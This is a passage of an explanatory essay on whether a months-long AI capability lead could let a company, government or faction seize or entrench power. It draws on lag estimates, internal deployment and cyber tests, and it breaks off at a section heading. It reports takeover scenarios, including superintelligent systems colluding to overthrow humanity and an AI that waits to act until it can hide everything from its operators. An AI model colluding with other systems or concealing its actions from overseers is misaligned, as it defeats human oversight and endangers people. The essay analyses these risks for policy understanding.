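# Is an AI lead of a few months enough to seize or entrench power?

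## What is the dispute about?

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. A small number of companies, most of them in the United States and some in China, build these models and often overtake one another. When one company's model gains a new ability, such as finding serious flaws in widely used software without human help, a competitor's model tends to follow within months. Later, a model of similar ability appears that anyone can download. Researchers, officials and the companies themselves disagree about how this pattern affects the danger of concentrated power, in which one company, one government or a small group of people gains control that nobody else can check or undo.

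One camp holds that nobody can build lasting control on an advantage that disappears within months, because anyone who used a superior model against others would soon face models just as good. On this view, concentration becomes a serious worry only if capabilities start to spread more slowly, for example because the leaders keep their methods secret. David Sacks, then the White House's special adviser on AI, took this position for companies in an August 2025 post, reproduced in full in Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025). He wrote that several firms kept leapfrogging each other and that this had so far prevented any single entity from holding all the control, though he allowed that it could change. Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) summarized the post as saying that competing models spread power around. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, a paper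 for the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, Graylin extends the argument to states and asks Washington to accept that "any software-based advantage is temporary".

The other camp replies that the length of a lead matters much less than whether its holder can use it before others catch up. The holder might stage a coup, carry out a cyber operation against an adversary, or use AI to improve AI so fast that the lead grows. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) quotes the essayist Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks it plausible that "a lead of mere months could be decisive" if those months separate roughly human-level systems from clearly superhuman ones. In *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, the American AI developer Anthropic also expects that a regime with a new military capability could field it within weeks.

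Both camps agree that the answer depends on what a temporary advantage delivers. Abiri (2025) grants this in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, while arguing that AI leads are too short to justify giving up safety rules for speed. Graylin makes an exception for a leader willing to launch an untested system at once in an all-out attack, though he expects the retaliation to be devastating. The disagreement is therefore about whether the leader's exclusive period is longer than its exploitation time. The exclusive period is how long the leader has a capability before anyone affected has either the same capability or an adequate defence. The exploitation time is how long the leader needs to prepare a use of the capability, carry it out and consolidate the result. Sacks and Graylin think the exclusive period will be too short for anything lasting, while Aschenbrenner thinks some uses will fit inside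 it.

### Leads, gaps and followers

A lead is the calendar time between the leader reaching a capability and a follower reaching the same one. If one company's model can first do a certain programming job in January and a rival's can first do it in May, the lead was four months. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures it this way, counting the days until a later model matches an earlier frontier score.

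A capability gap is how much more the leader's system can do than the follower's at one moment. The same lag in months can go with a small gap or a very large one, depending on how fast the field is moving. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), a survey by the organisation behind the Firefox browser, gives figures for both, using measurements of the longest task a model can complete, expressed in the hours a skilled person would need. Freely downloadable models lagged the best closed models by about 4.4 months, which meant the closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long. On Mozilla's fit, task length for closed models doubled every 5.5 months, and 2^(4.4/5.5) is 1.74. If task length doubled every month instead, the same lag would give a factor of 2^4.4, or about 21.

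A follower is anyone who would end the leader's advantage by catching up. For a company selling a coding assistant, the follower is a rival firm. For a government with a new way to break into foreign networks, it is the state being targeted. Domestic bodies that check power can also be followers. A regulator is behind, for example, if a company's AI can disguise the company's conduct faster than the regulator's staff can analyse it.

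Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holder to others, as when a second and third company learn to build models that reason step by step. The word is also commonly used to mean adoption, the process by which factories, armies and public offices put a technology to work. *Diffuse and Democratize* (Masoud, 2026) uses it this way, drawing on the political scientist Jeffrey Ding. A country can be strong in one sense and weak in the other. For example, it may have access to an excellent model but not have reorganised its tax office to use it.

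An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run, given enough hardware. The weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Well-known examples are Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba, and DeepSeek's models. Open-weight does not mean open-source. Mozilla looked at sixteen notable releases, and none included the information about training data that the standard definition of open source requires. Open-weight releases matter for the question of power because the developer cannot recall the files and, as Anthropic points out, users can remove any safeguards the developer built in.

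Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply. A company can do this with its own models, keeping the largest in-house and selling smaller ones trained on its outputs. A competitor can also do it by sending many questions to a public service and training on the answers. Anthropic accuses Chinese labs of doing this illicitly and on a large scale. Graylin considers the practice common, including among American labs.

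### Seizing power, entrenching it, and dominating everyone

Seizing power means illegitimately taking control of a state, or of other states, usually in one short episode. The textbook case is a group of officers occupying the parliament and the broadcaster overnight. An AI lead might let a much smaller group attempt the same thing.

Entrenching power means making an advantage hard to reverse even after the lead that produced it has ended. Suppose a governing party has, for half a year, a far better system for analysing communications than anyone else in the country, and uses it to identify and break up the opposition. By the time the opposition's supporters get an equally good system, their organisers are in prison. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) instead uses "entrench" for a lead that itself persists, because some firms or nations can keep outspending everyone else on computing power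 and so control capabilities that smaller players never reach. The paper predicts this only where further improvements in performance remain valuable. Where they stop being useful at some point, as they do once speech is transcribed without errors, smaller players eventually catch up.

A decisive strategic advantage is an advantage large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals together. A recurring example in the literature is a state that could disable every opponent's defences, including nuclear forces, with little loss or risk to itself. Definitions differ on whether the advantage has to last. Amadori and colleagues require superiority sufficient to achieve military and economic dominance over the rest of the world. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure other countries about its AI, adds the ability "to sustain that position indefinitely".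 This difference matters for short leads, because under the first definition a state could hold a decisive strategic advantage in March and lose it in June, while under the second a lead of a few months could at most be a way to get one.

A coup takes much less than dominating other countries. People who take over their own country have to overcome its courts, its legislature and any soldiers who refuse to go along, but they can succeed while several foreign powers remain stronger than they are.

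### Four different leads

An AI lead stated in months may refer to any of four gaps, which can change independently.

Sacks meant one company's lead over another. That lead ends when a competitor releases an equally capable model. Customers benefit from having two firms with the capability instead of one, but access for everyone outside those firms still depends on what the firms choose to sell.

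A closed model is one whose developer keeps the weights and offers the model, if at all, as a service. Once an open-weight model catches up with closed ones, the capability is available to anyone with the hardware, including people every commercial provider would turn away.

Discussions of one country's lead over another nearly always concern the United States and China. Writers often merge this lead with the lead over open-weight models, because so many leading Chinese models have been open-weight. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, for example, starts from Mozilla's estimate for open-weight models and moves to a larger one for Chinese models, as though both measured the same gap and it had grown. The two leads can differ, however. Anthropic observes that Chinese laboratories now tend to keep their best models to themselves, and Raschka's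 comparison includes an open-weight model from Amazon, an American company. The country lead is also independent of the company lead, since five American firms can be level with one another and all ahead of every firm in China.

The lead that outsiders find hardest to see is the gap between the model a developer uses internally and the one it sells. OpenAI has reported that it spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4. In *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), half of the 20 participants who clearly addressed the question expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research internal, and a fifth expected public release. Participants also named pressures against keeping them internal, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a habit of boasting. Developers can also restrict a release, as Anthropic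 did in April 2026 when it gave Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities, to selected partners only.

An internal lead makes the other three longer than they look. Suppose that a company uses a model privately for six months, then releases it, and that a rival matches it three months after the release. Published comparisons will show a lead of three months, although the company had the capability nine months before its rival did. (If the rival also sat on its model for a while, the true figure is smaller again.)

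### Who could hold a lead

A company is the obvious holder of an AI lead, since companies train the frontier models and control the data centres that run them. It has money, staff and perhaps access to its customers' systems, but normally no police or army. Its lead is over rival firms and, in a different way, over the authorities that supervise it.

The lead may also belong to a few people inside a company. An executive or a handful of engineers who control an internal model could use it in ways their colleagues know nothing about. The rest of the company and its board would then be behind too, perhaps only because nobody had told them about the model. One participant in *AI Researchers' Views* called internal-only deployment a big risk factor "because there's just less information".

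A government can gain an AI lead by contracting with companies, compelling them, or running its own project, and it already commands forces that a company lacks. When it competes with other states, the rivals behind it are their governments and AI industries. But a state is seldom a single actor, and Amadori and colleagues say it is unclear whether a state that won an AI race would remain stable internally.

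The lead could also belong to a faction of a government, such as a leader's inner circle or a security service that keeps a capability from the legislature and the rest of the armed forces. It hardly matters to such a group when a foreign laboratory catches up. Its relevant lead lasts until judges, members of parliament or other commanders have comparable tools, or at least find out what the group is doing. Different holders of a lead can also combine. Sacks most feared an alliance of corporate and state power.

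### How a capability spreads

Publication is the most direct route. A paper that explains a method saves its readers the work of discovering it, and *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020) argues that this most affects people skilled enough to apply a result but not to find it themselves. Releasing a model's weights goes further, because recipients get the finished model.

Distillation lets a follower copy the abilities of a leader's model without knowing how the leader produced them. The follower must be able to query the model, so distillation works poorly if the leader keeps the model for internal use.

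Employees who change jobs take with them knowledge that companies no longer publish. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) describes these moves as the main way improvements in training efficiency spread at the time, because developers had become reluctant to share even basic details. Confidentiality agreements can protect a specific secret, but Abiri notes that they do not stop people from taking their general know-how with them.

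A competitor or foreign intelligence service that steals a model's weights can get the complete model in one step. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) points out that this can happen before the developer has released anything. Theft is therefore one of the few ways outsiders could end a lead based only on unreleased models.

Finally, others may make the same discovery independently. Cheaper hardware and more efficient training make this possible for developers with smaller budgets. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* also considers the opposite extreme, a finding that only a handful of the world's best scientists could have made. In that case, followers can't rely on rediscovery and have to wait to learn it through one of the other routes.

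## How long do leads last now, and what is a month worth?

Most published estimates of an AI lead concern open-weight models, because anyone can check when a developer posted the weights. In 2026, those estimates ranged from about two months to ten. Some of that range comes from real changes during the year, and a good deal of it from differences in what each group of researchers counted.

### Open-weight models behind the closed frontier

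Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, estimated on 29 May 2026 that the best open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed models on average since the start of the year. It compared models using the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results on many benchmarks, or standardised tests, into one score. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, Epoch's researchers found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than that day's best open-weight model. An earlier Epoch study, covering January 2023 to October 2025, found an average gap of three months.

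"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. To account for error in the scores, Epoch AI recalculated the index many times from resampled test results and counted an open model as having caught up if it won at least 5% of those comparisons. When Epoch instead required the open model's best estimate to be higher, the lag grew to six months. The gap in points also supports a longer figure, since the best open model trailed the best closed one by 8 points on average. Epoch has found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points equal almost seven months of progress. GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 are also about 8 points apart, and OpenAI released them eight and a half months apart. Four months is a fair estimate of how old a closed model has to be before the best open one can plausibly rival it, but it understates how much progress separates them.

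Mozilla's September 2026 estimate that open models trail closed ones by 4.4 months is based on data from METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR's "50% time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Mozilla estimated that this horizon doubled every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months.

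Forecasts of that kind have a poor record. In June 2026, Doubleword's *Prediction* (2026) extrapolated the trend on one benchmark and projected that the lag would reach zero around 3 December, though the company warned that a single benchmark gives an incomplete picture. Raschka put the lag at 93 days on 3 December.

He used an index that the testing firm Artificial Analysis maintains to compare models over time. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, scored 337, a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind. Anthropic's Fable 5.2 led the closed models with 368.

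Kimi's lag was only 64 days when Moonshot posted the weights on 4 November, but it grew to 93 days over the next 29 days because no better open-weight model came out. The lag always grows by a day each day until someone releases a better one, and then it drops. A figure quoted on the day of a release therefore shows the follower at its closest, while an average over several months, such as Epoch's, also includes the long waits between releases.

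In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first public figures on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking skills. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, with older closed models. On 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a piece of software, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from February, a lag of four months. On simulated company networks, where a model has to plan and carry out a long attack alone, it got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. AISI regards the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. Its internal tests of open models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months.

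Epoch AI's later figure for cyber skills is at the long end of AISI's range. Its *Open-weight models*, a dated list of findings, gives six to seven months for Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 as of 16 October 2026, based on a cyber version of the index. Epoch's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* describes assembling such an index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test how well a model can build a working attack.

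### Which tests, and which direction in time

The measured lag between open and closed models can double depending on the choice of test. *How far behind are open models*, a spring 2026 analysis by the developers of a private coding benchmark called WeirdML, compared the two groups on 17 benchmarks. It set score thresholds on each benchmark, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between the first closed model and the first open model to cross each one. Open models were four to six months behind on tests with public questions and eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions. The likely reason is that developers of open models tune them to the public tests or fail to remove the test questions from their training data. Epoch says the same problem may make its own four-month estimate too low.

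The private figure may in turn be too high. Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese open models through outside hosting companies, and a faulty installation can make a model look worse than it is. Closed models may also have had an unfair advantage on some supposedly private tests, since OpenAI had access to material from one of them. A reasonable estimate of the lead in general ability is six months or a little more, with a wide margin on either side.

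Tests also go out of date. On 1 September, Mozilla found the best open model three points behind the leader on Artificial Analysis's main index. By 27 November, Tom's Hardware was reporting an 18-point gap, with Fable 5.2 at 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro at 47. The American companies had released stronger models in between, but Artificial Analysis had also added tests to the index on which Chinese models did worse. Raschka avoided this problem by using the index built for comparisons over time. The 18-point gap on one index and the 93-day lag on the other describe the same two companies' models within a week of each other.

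Researchers disagree on whether the lag is shrinking. AISI found that it had shortened for cyber skills, while the WeirdML developers found that the general lag had grown since January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) offer a way to reconcile such findings in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, an August analysis from the industry research firm SemiAnalysis. They divide the history of language models into an era of early scaling, an era of reasoning models and the present era of agents, which carry out long tasks with tools. A closed laboratory jumps ahead at the start of each era, and the others then work out how it did so. On their benchmarks, open models caught up with the closed model that began each new era in half the time it had taken in the era before. Researchers will therefore find the lag growing if they measure just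 after a jump and shrinking if they measure late in an era.

These figures all measure past leads, because researchers can time a gap only after a follower has closed it. AISI's four-month figure is how long it took to match models from February 2026. It can't show how long it will take to match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April produced some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. A leader who wants to exploit such a jump needs to know how long the advantage will last, and past lags are only a rough guide.

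### Weights that few can run

An open-weight release ends a lead only for people with the hardware to run the model. Alibaba said in July 2026 that it planned to publish the weights of Qwen3.8 Max, a model with 2.4 trillion parameters, NDTV reported. At one byte per parameter, those weights take up 2.4 terabytes. Nvidia's Rubin R200 accelerator has 288 gigabytes of memory, according to Tom's Hardware, so storing the weights would take nine of them, and running the model would require additional memory. Developers run short of capacity too. Moonshot paused new subscriptions less than two days after launching Kimi K3 in July because demand had nearly used up its computing capacity.

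Smaller open models lag the frontier by much longer. Mozilla found that in September the best open model for a single server scored ten points below the top of the index, and the best for a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. In November, the open models that Tom's Hardware described as suitable for running locally scored 20, against 65 for the frontier. Epoch estimated in August 2025 that frontier performance reaches consumer hardware within a year. A rival state can buy or rent a data centre, so the lag that matters for it is the three to seven months for the largest models. A newspaper or an opposition party trying to keep up with its own government may be closer to a year behind, unless a commercial provider will host the large model for it.

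### Is the lag growing again?

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to fourteen, according to Epoch AI. Estimates from late 2026 are close to that average. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* gives six and a half months, and ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* gives six to seven, or thirteen to fourteen if Chinese laboratories could no longer follow closely behind American ones. The estimates of six to seven months are roughly double Raschka's figure for Kimi K3.1 Pro, also a Chinese model, so the choice of index probably explains some of the difference here too.

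In late November 2026 several outlets reported that the lag might widen because of new limits on renting American chips abroad and stronger defences against distillation. Tom's Hardware said it could be "up to nine months", but the article names no source for this projection. The article also presents Epoch's figure of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in overall intelligence, although Epoch measured only cyber skills.

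*US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, in The Business Times, offers firmer evidence, though it relies on anonymous insiders. Z.ai missed its November date for GLM-5.5 and may not release it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all access to overseas computing power, which could delay Kimi K4 until about the middle of 2027. Such delays would lengthen the measured lag, which grows every day until the next good release. If nobody released a better open-weight model than Kimi K3.1 Pro before July 2027, the 93-day lag Raschka reported would grow to ten months. That is close to a worst case for the followers, because Amazon and others are also releasing open models. In early December the measured lags were still the three and six months that Raschka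 reported.

### One company ahead of another

The leading companies stay ahead of one another for much less time. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (8 July 2026), GPT-4 topped Epoch's index for about a year after March 2023, and the next longest run, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since February 2024 and that the median model spent about seven weeks at the top.

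A model typically stays at the top for seven weeks, but a company can hold the lead for longer by replacing its own record holder. Epoch's list of record-setting reasoning models starts with OpenAI's o1-mini in September 2024, followed by OpenAI's o1 in December. The first model from another company is Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of March 2025, more than six months after o1-mini.

Many of these changes at the top are too small to matter. At 14 points a year, seven weeks of progress is about 2 points, less than the error on most models' scores. In Epoch's May data, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 were all within half a point of one another. This is good evidence for Sacks's argument about companies, at least for products on sale. In the first half of 2026, nobody had a general advantage over every competitor large enough to plan around.

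### The models that companies keep to themselves

All of these lags run from one public release to another, so they leave out the time a company spent with a model before releasing it. Outsiders can only estimate that time from individual cases. In *How useful is the information you get*, a 2026 essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck and Anders point out that OpenAI finished the main training stage of GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it. They also say that OpenAI kept o1 secret for ten months, since an early version existed by November 2023 and the first public version came out in September 2024.

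The o1 case shows how much public release dates can understate a lead. DeepSeek released R1, its open-weight answer to o1, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months after o1's public release. Counting from the early version of o1 in November 2023, the lag was fourteen months. That is an upper limit, because the early version was presumably weaker than the one OpenAI released, and DeepSeek must have had R1 for some time before posting it.

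Buck and Anders think competition has since shortened the internal lead. Companies now usually release a model soon after they finish training and testing it. Anthropic held back Claude Mythos Preview but published its test results about a month after staff began using the model. Outsiders learned what the model could do but couldn't use it, while Anthropic's selected partners were already using it to find and fix bugs.

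The essay estimates that a job inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future. This is a guess, although it is similar to the median view of the company employees Buck asked. It also concerns knowledge useful for AI safety, so it is not a substitute for a measured lead in capability. Buck and Anders expect the internal lead to grow again if one company pulls far enough ahead that it no longer has to release its best model to keep its customers. They think this could happen if, for example, AI speeds up the company's own research. In that case, the public lag would be least informative about the true lag when a lead was most useful.

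### From months to multiples

To turn a lag into a capability gap, suppose that the leader's time horizon doubles every D months. After t months it is H × 2^(t/D), where H is the horizon at the start. A follower with a lag of L months has the horizon that the leader had L months ago, which is H × 2^((t−L)/D). Dividing the leader's horizon by the follower's leaves

2^(L/D).

Mozilla's ratio of 1.74 comes from this formula. With a lag of four months and a doubling time of four months (Mozilla fitted 3.9 months for open models), the exponent is 1 and the leader's model can handle tasks twice as long. The Decoder reported that Lyptus Research also got a ratio of 2 for hacking tasks in spring 2026, estimating that task length doubled every 5.7 months and that open models were 5.7 months behind.

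| Lag | Ratio if task length doubles every 5.5 months | Ratio if it doubles every 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 weeks (median time at the top of Epoch's index) | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| 93 days (Raschka, Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 1.5 | 1.7 |
| 4 months (Epoch AI, lenient standard) | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 7 months (AISI, simulated networks) | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| 9 months (Tom's Hardware, projection) | 3.1 | 4.8 |

The table applies lags measured on a general index or on cyber tests to task length. The lags are only roughly the same, so the figures are approximate. At the 2026 rate of progress, a lead of a few months means the leader's AI can do tasks one and a half to four times as long.

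If the lag stays constant, so does the ratio between the models' time horizons, but the difference in hours keeps growing. At a ratio of 1.74, a closed model with a 12-hour horizon is about five hours ahead of an open one. Two doublings later, the closed model can handle 48 hours of work and the open one just under 28. If progress speeds up so that the doubling time halves, the ratio is squared, from 1.74 to about 3, which is the same effect as doubling the lag.

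More computing power can lengthen a model's horizon by as much as months of progress would. Lyptus found that GPT-5.3 Codex had a horizon of 3.1 hours when it could use two million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) and 10.5 hours when it could use ten million. That 3.4-fold increase would have taken about ten months of progress at Lyptus's doubling time. A follower with plenty of hardware might make up for an older model this way, and a leader with both the better model and the larger data centre can combine the two advantages. Weaker models may not gain as much from longer runs, though. AISI allowed each model up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its main simulated network, and GLM-5.2 still got stuck partway.

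### What the ratio hides

For many tasks, a lead makes either no difference or all the difference, so a ratio of 1.74 doesn't mean that the follower can do a little more than half of what the leader can. Mozilla says both kinds of model can do jobs of under eight hours and neither can do jobs of over twelve, so the lead matters only in between. That is too simple, because a time horizon is the task length at which a model fails half the time, and the chance of success falls gradually as tasks get longer. But it does show why the same lead can be worthless for drafting letters and decisive for a long engineering project.

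The threshold is sharper for attacks with many steps. AISI's main simulated network requires an attacker to complete 32 steps in sequence, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. If the steps are independent, a model that succeeds at each step 99% of the time completes the whole chain in 72% of attempts. At 95% per step, that falls to 19%, and at 90% to 3%. Two models that perform almost equally well on short tasks can therefore have very different success rates on a complete attack. In AISI's test, GLM-5.2 kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 for the first eleven steps and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the skill for a particular step or the ability to follow a long plan.

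Some tasks have no useful halfway point. For example, crashing a browser is of little use to an attacker who wants to take over the computer. AISI and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested Kimi K3 on 41 flaws in the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs the code on web pages, and measured how far it got towards a full takeover. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*, it did better than GLM-5.2 but failed at the hardest levels. Kimi K3 was only 95 days behind the closed frontier on Raschka's general index when its weights came out, so a follower can be about three months behind in general ability and still lack the skill an attacker needs.

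## Why might diffusion make a short lead harmless?

Sacks and Graylin infer from the shortness of AI leads that nobody can build lasting control on one. Several steps lie between those two claims, and other writers have argued for them in more detail. Put together, the case has four premises:

1. The leader faces everyone else together. It has to outmatch all its followers combined, so being ahead of the runner-up is not enough.
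2. The capability gap is small at any moment. Followers always have something nearly as good.
3. Turning a model into power takes longer than copying the model.
4. Followers use what they copy to defend themselves.

If all of this is true, a leader who sets out to use a superior model against others will still be preparing when those others get an equally capable model and use it to stop the attempt.

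### One against all

Suppose five companies have equal staff and hardware, and the leader's model makes it r times as effective as each of the other four. The leader outweighs the four together only if r is greater than 4. Task length gives a rough idea of how long a lead that would take. With a lag of L months and a doubling time of D, the ratio of task lengths, 2^(L/D), has to exceed the number of followers, k, so the leader needs

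L > D × log2(k).

With four followers and a doubling time of four months, the leader must be more than eight months ahead, which is longer than most of the lags researchers measured in 2026. With a doubling time of one month, being more than two months ahead would be enough. These figures only illustrate how much the number of followers matters and how quickly faster progress can cancel that effect, because handling longer tasks is not the same as having power.

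The sum also assumes that the followers act together, and they may not want to. A rival company may be the leader's supplier or hope to share in its gains, and each follower would rather leave a confrontation to somebody else. Followers can also disappear, as Kokotajlo (2025) points out in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superhuman AI arrives within a few years, and in one of its endings the American companies merge. In the same discussion, Lukas Finnveden worried that if several companies built superintelligent systems and none of the systems shared human aims, they might cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains. Another participant thought that one system might get a larger share by siding with people against the others, and a third replied that people could never enforce such a bargain.

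The premise that others with comparable models would resist a power grab is most plausible between hostile states, because a government that expects an attack has strong reason to fight back. It is much less plausible within one country, where other companies may see no benefit in opposing a government that buys from them, and foreign powers with equally good models may decide not to intervene.

### How small is the gap?

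Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, made the best-known argument for a small gap between the strongest AI system and the rest in his 2018 post *Takeoff Speeds*. A takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. Christiano reasoned that before anybody has an incredibly intelligent AI, somebody will have a slightly worse one that already brings almost as much economic growth and military strength. Because developers compete to make AI useful, they are unlikely to leave a huge improvement for one company to find. The strongest system would therefore appear when many others are nearly as strong.

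Christiano called this a slow takeoff, meaning that the world economy would double over a complete four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Even in a slow takeoff, the period of very rapid change would last only a few years. But Christiano also gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*.

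The standard counterexample is human evolution. Chimpanzees have brains built much like ours, yet they have far less than a tenth of our effect on the planet. Christiano answered that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, whereas developers do select AI for it, so AI's usefulness should grow more smoothly. Eliezer Yudkowsky, his opponent in the debate, replied that a system with 95% of the technology need not have even 10% of the effect. He gave the example of an AI that would wait if it expected to hide only 95% of what it does, because its operators would notice the rest, but would act if it expected to hide everything.

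People who plan to use an AI against others face the same threshold. A group that expects investigators to catch it has a reason to hold back, and a slightly better tool might remove that reason. Christiano's argument is persuasive about the average of many uses, such as the growth of an economy, but less reassuring about any single use. Kimi K3's failure at the hardest levels of the Chrome test is a small example.

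Abiri disputes what he calls the Durable Lead Assumption, the belief that a burst of fast, unregulated development can create a technological lead that rivals cannot quickly close. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between two models' answers, the best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 to 1.6 on the mathematics test MATH. These gaps narrowed while the United States had about ten times China's AI computing infrastructure and, in 2024, attracted $109 billion of private AI investment against China's $9.3 billion. Abiri also doubts that export controls on chips can preserve a lead, citing a study of thirty semiconductor companies that found no evidence that the controls had hindered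 innovation at the firms they affected.

The figures are good evidence that money and hardware alone do not keep a country far ahead, but they make the models look closer than they were. Once the best models answer nearly every question on a test, the gap between their scores disappears, even if one of them is more capable at other tasks. Votes between two chat answers are also weak evidence of which model could complete a 32-step attack on a company network. The lag of six to seven months that researchers reported for Chinese models in late 2026 is a better guide. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, a model with a six-month lead can still complete tasks 2.8 times as long.

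Whether the gap stays at that size depends on the shape of the growth curve. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out three cases on the 80,000 Hours podcast. If every AI improves exponentially, the ratios of power between their owners stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, a small lead widens. The worst case is a sudden leap, such as an algorithmic discovery, that its first owner can use to find the next leap before anyone else. Christiano's premise therefore needs more than smooth progress, because growth can be smooth and still so fast that a follower three months behind is hopelessly outclassed.

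### From a model to power

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the fullest case that putting AI to use takes much longer than building it. Their *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) compares AI with electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades. In his slides on the essay, Narayanan separates the invention of a method, such as the language model, from the products that companies build with it, such as an AI code editor. Early adoption follows, and then adaptation, when people and organisations change how they work. Laws and professional norms have to change too. Narayanan compares this with factories, which had to reorganise production before they benefited from electric power. A companion piece from September 2025, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, adds that AI does its good or harm when somebody deploys it, which gives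 institutions many chances to intervene along the way.

If a lead lasts only a few months, the argument goes, the leader will have barely started reorganising anything by the time followers match its model. This is convincing for any plan that works through the whole economy. A country that hoped to use a better model to outproduce its rivals would need new factories, new suppliers and retrained workers, so four months of exclusive access would hardly matter.

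But defenders also have to adopt AI, and they face the same delays. If a hospital network gets a model equal to the attacker's after four months and then takes a year to build it into its security, it is exposed for sixteen months. A Mozilla developer survey provides evidence of this second delay for open-weight models. Developers got open models into production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. Larger companies did better with closed models but no better with open ones, so Mozilla blames a lack of tools rather than money. Of some 1,400 respondents, 27% named infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle, 26% named security, privacy or compliance, and 24% named maintenance. Only 17% said the models were not good enough.

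A small group may also escape most of the delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe, which come from training staff, winning consent, satisfying regulators and rearranging the work of thousands of people. Conspirators inside a security service need only a few tasks done, and they can ignore the rules that slow everyone else down. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) lists defenders' heavier bureaucracy among the attacker's advantages. Among the defenders' advantages, it lists the time an attack takes, since intruders have to find their way around a network that its owners know better. Slow adoption therefore protects followers best against ambitions that require a whole society to change, and it may help an attacker whose plan needs only a few people and some access.

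### Weights without the hardware

Few followers own the hardware to run the largest open-weight models. According to Mozilla, Kimi K3 needs dozens of accelerators, the specialised chips that run large AI models. A newspaper without them has to rent access from a provider, which may depend on the leader for chips or answer to the government the newspaper is investigating.

Hardware also determines how many copies of a model somebody can run at once, and diffusion of the weights does not close a gap in hardware. Abiri points out that America's tenfold advantage in computing infrastructure has not produced a lasting lead in model quality. But if two countries have equally good models and use the same share of their hardware to run them, the one with ten times the hardware can run about ten times as many copies. It can then search ten times as much software for flaws or read ten times as many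 intercepted messages.

Falling prices help followers with smaller budgets. Abiri reports that the price of running a model of a fixed standard fell 280-fold in about two years, from $20 per million tokens in late 2022 to $0.07. Mozilla reports a much smaller fall for a model as good as GPT-4, about 60-fold in 45 months. It also recorded the first rise in an open model's list price in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its charge for output by a factor of between 2.3 and 4.6. Lower running costs matter most for defensive jobs of a fixed size. A company that needs to check its own code once, thoroughly, will eventually be able to afford it, however many copies of a model its enemy is running. Costs fall for the enemy too, so lower prices do not help much in a contest where each side keeps adding copies.

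### Defence with the second-best model

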